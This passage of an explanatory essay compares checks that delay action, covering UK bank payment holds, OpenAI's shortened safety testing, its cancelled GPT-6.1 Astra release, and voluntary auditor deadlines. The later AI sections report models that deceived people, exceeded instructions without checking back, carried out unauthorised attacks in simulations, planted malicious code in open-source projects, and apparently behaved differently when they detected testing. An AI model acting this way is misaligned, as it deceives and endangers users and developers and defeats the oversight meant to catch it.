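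Earlier that month, a separate rule had made banks refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Many banks had previously given refunds only under a voluntary code, so the rule gives banks a stronger reason to use their power to delay transfers. Suppose a bank estimates a 2% chance that a £5,000 transfer is a scam, and that holding it to call the customer would cost the bank £20 and stop any scam. The expected loss is £100, so the call is worthwhile overall. A bank that pays no refunds would still save £20 by not calling, but a bank that must pay half has an expected loss of £50 and therefore saves money by making the call.

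The results so far are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to these scams fell by 2% in 2024, to about £451 million, and cases fell by 20%. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier, although cases fell again.

These totals can't show whether holding payments works, because the two rules began in the same month and losses also depend on how many scams criminals attempt. A better test would compare scam losses on payments just above a bank's threshold for a hold with losses on payments just below it.

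### Testing AI models before release

An AI developer can test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, but testing delays sales. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4 but now gave testers days, sometimes less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the shortened testing was for o3 and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

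One tester told the Financial Times that this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". Another, quoted by Windows Central, said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. Many outlets repeated the story, but it comes from a single investigation that drew on eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. According to The Decoder, its updated safety framework, published the same month, combines automated tests with deeper reviews so that testing can keep pace with frequent updates. This answer is partly reasonable, because a program can repeat in an hour a test that once took people weeks. But automated tests, like planted cases, mostly cover problems that someone has already thought of, and people need time to find new ones. To settle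 the dispute, outsiders would need to know how many serious problems appeared after release that longer testing would have caught.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model with "High" capability, one of the framework's risk categories, until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. However, Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The SEC had feared that competition would put careful brokers under the same pressure.

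#### A cancelled release

OpenAI was releasing models very quickly in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, followed by two more models (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

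Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a release even when doing so hurt the company. It is weaker evidence that the tests were long enough, since that depends on the flaws in the models that passed.

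Developers had already been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for weeks when the results of a slow check arrived. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive developers and added malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use.

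Public incidents may have made OpenAI more cautious. It had recently disclosed that its agents accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. TechSpot reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. But IANS notes that the news reports don't link the government incidents to the cancelled model.

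#### Deadlines for outside auditors

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that governments should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to hurry. The American government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 3 December 2026, its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals in the agreement, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord".

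OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies will therefore have to choose auditors before the standards are due. The December deadline doesn't require a completed audit, and the accord is nonbinding, so it can't force a company to delay a release until the auditor has finished.

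### Who pays for delay and who pays for error

The four cases differ in who bears each cost and in what restored the check:

| Case | Main cost of delay | Main cost of error | What restored the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked access | Fast traders and their brokers | Brokers and other traders | A binding rule for all brokers |
| Meltdown | Computer users, through slower machines | Users whose data was exposed | Researchers' discovery, then repairs |
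| Instant payments | Customers waiting for a transfer | Scam victims, then mostly banks | A legal power to hold payments, alongside compulsory refunds |
| AI releases | The developer | Users and outsiders, as well as the developer | The developer's own tests |

In the cost model, a company that bears all of the delay cost D but only part of the harm H tends to check less than is best for everyone. Britain's refund rule partly corrects this by moving the cost of scams to the banks, which can hold the payments.

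Knight's case shows that bearing the cost of an error isn't enough to make a firm prevent it. Other traders were also affected, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight's orders made up most of the trading. But Knight itself lost almost 40 times as much as it later paid to settle with the SEC, so it already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an error, but had not recognised the risk. Liability encourages a firm to guard against dangers it knows about, but outside reviewers or deliberate tests may be needed to find the others.

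Delay hurts a firm more when its competitors don't also have to wait. When small brokers complained that the market access rule would remove their speed advantage, the SEC answered that the rule applied to every broker. All of them would be slower, but none could win customers by skipping the check. OpenAI had no such protection when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because its rivals could still release their own models.
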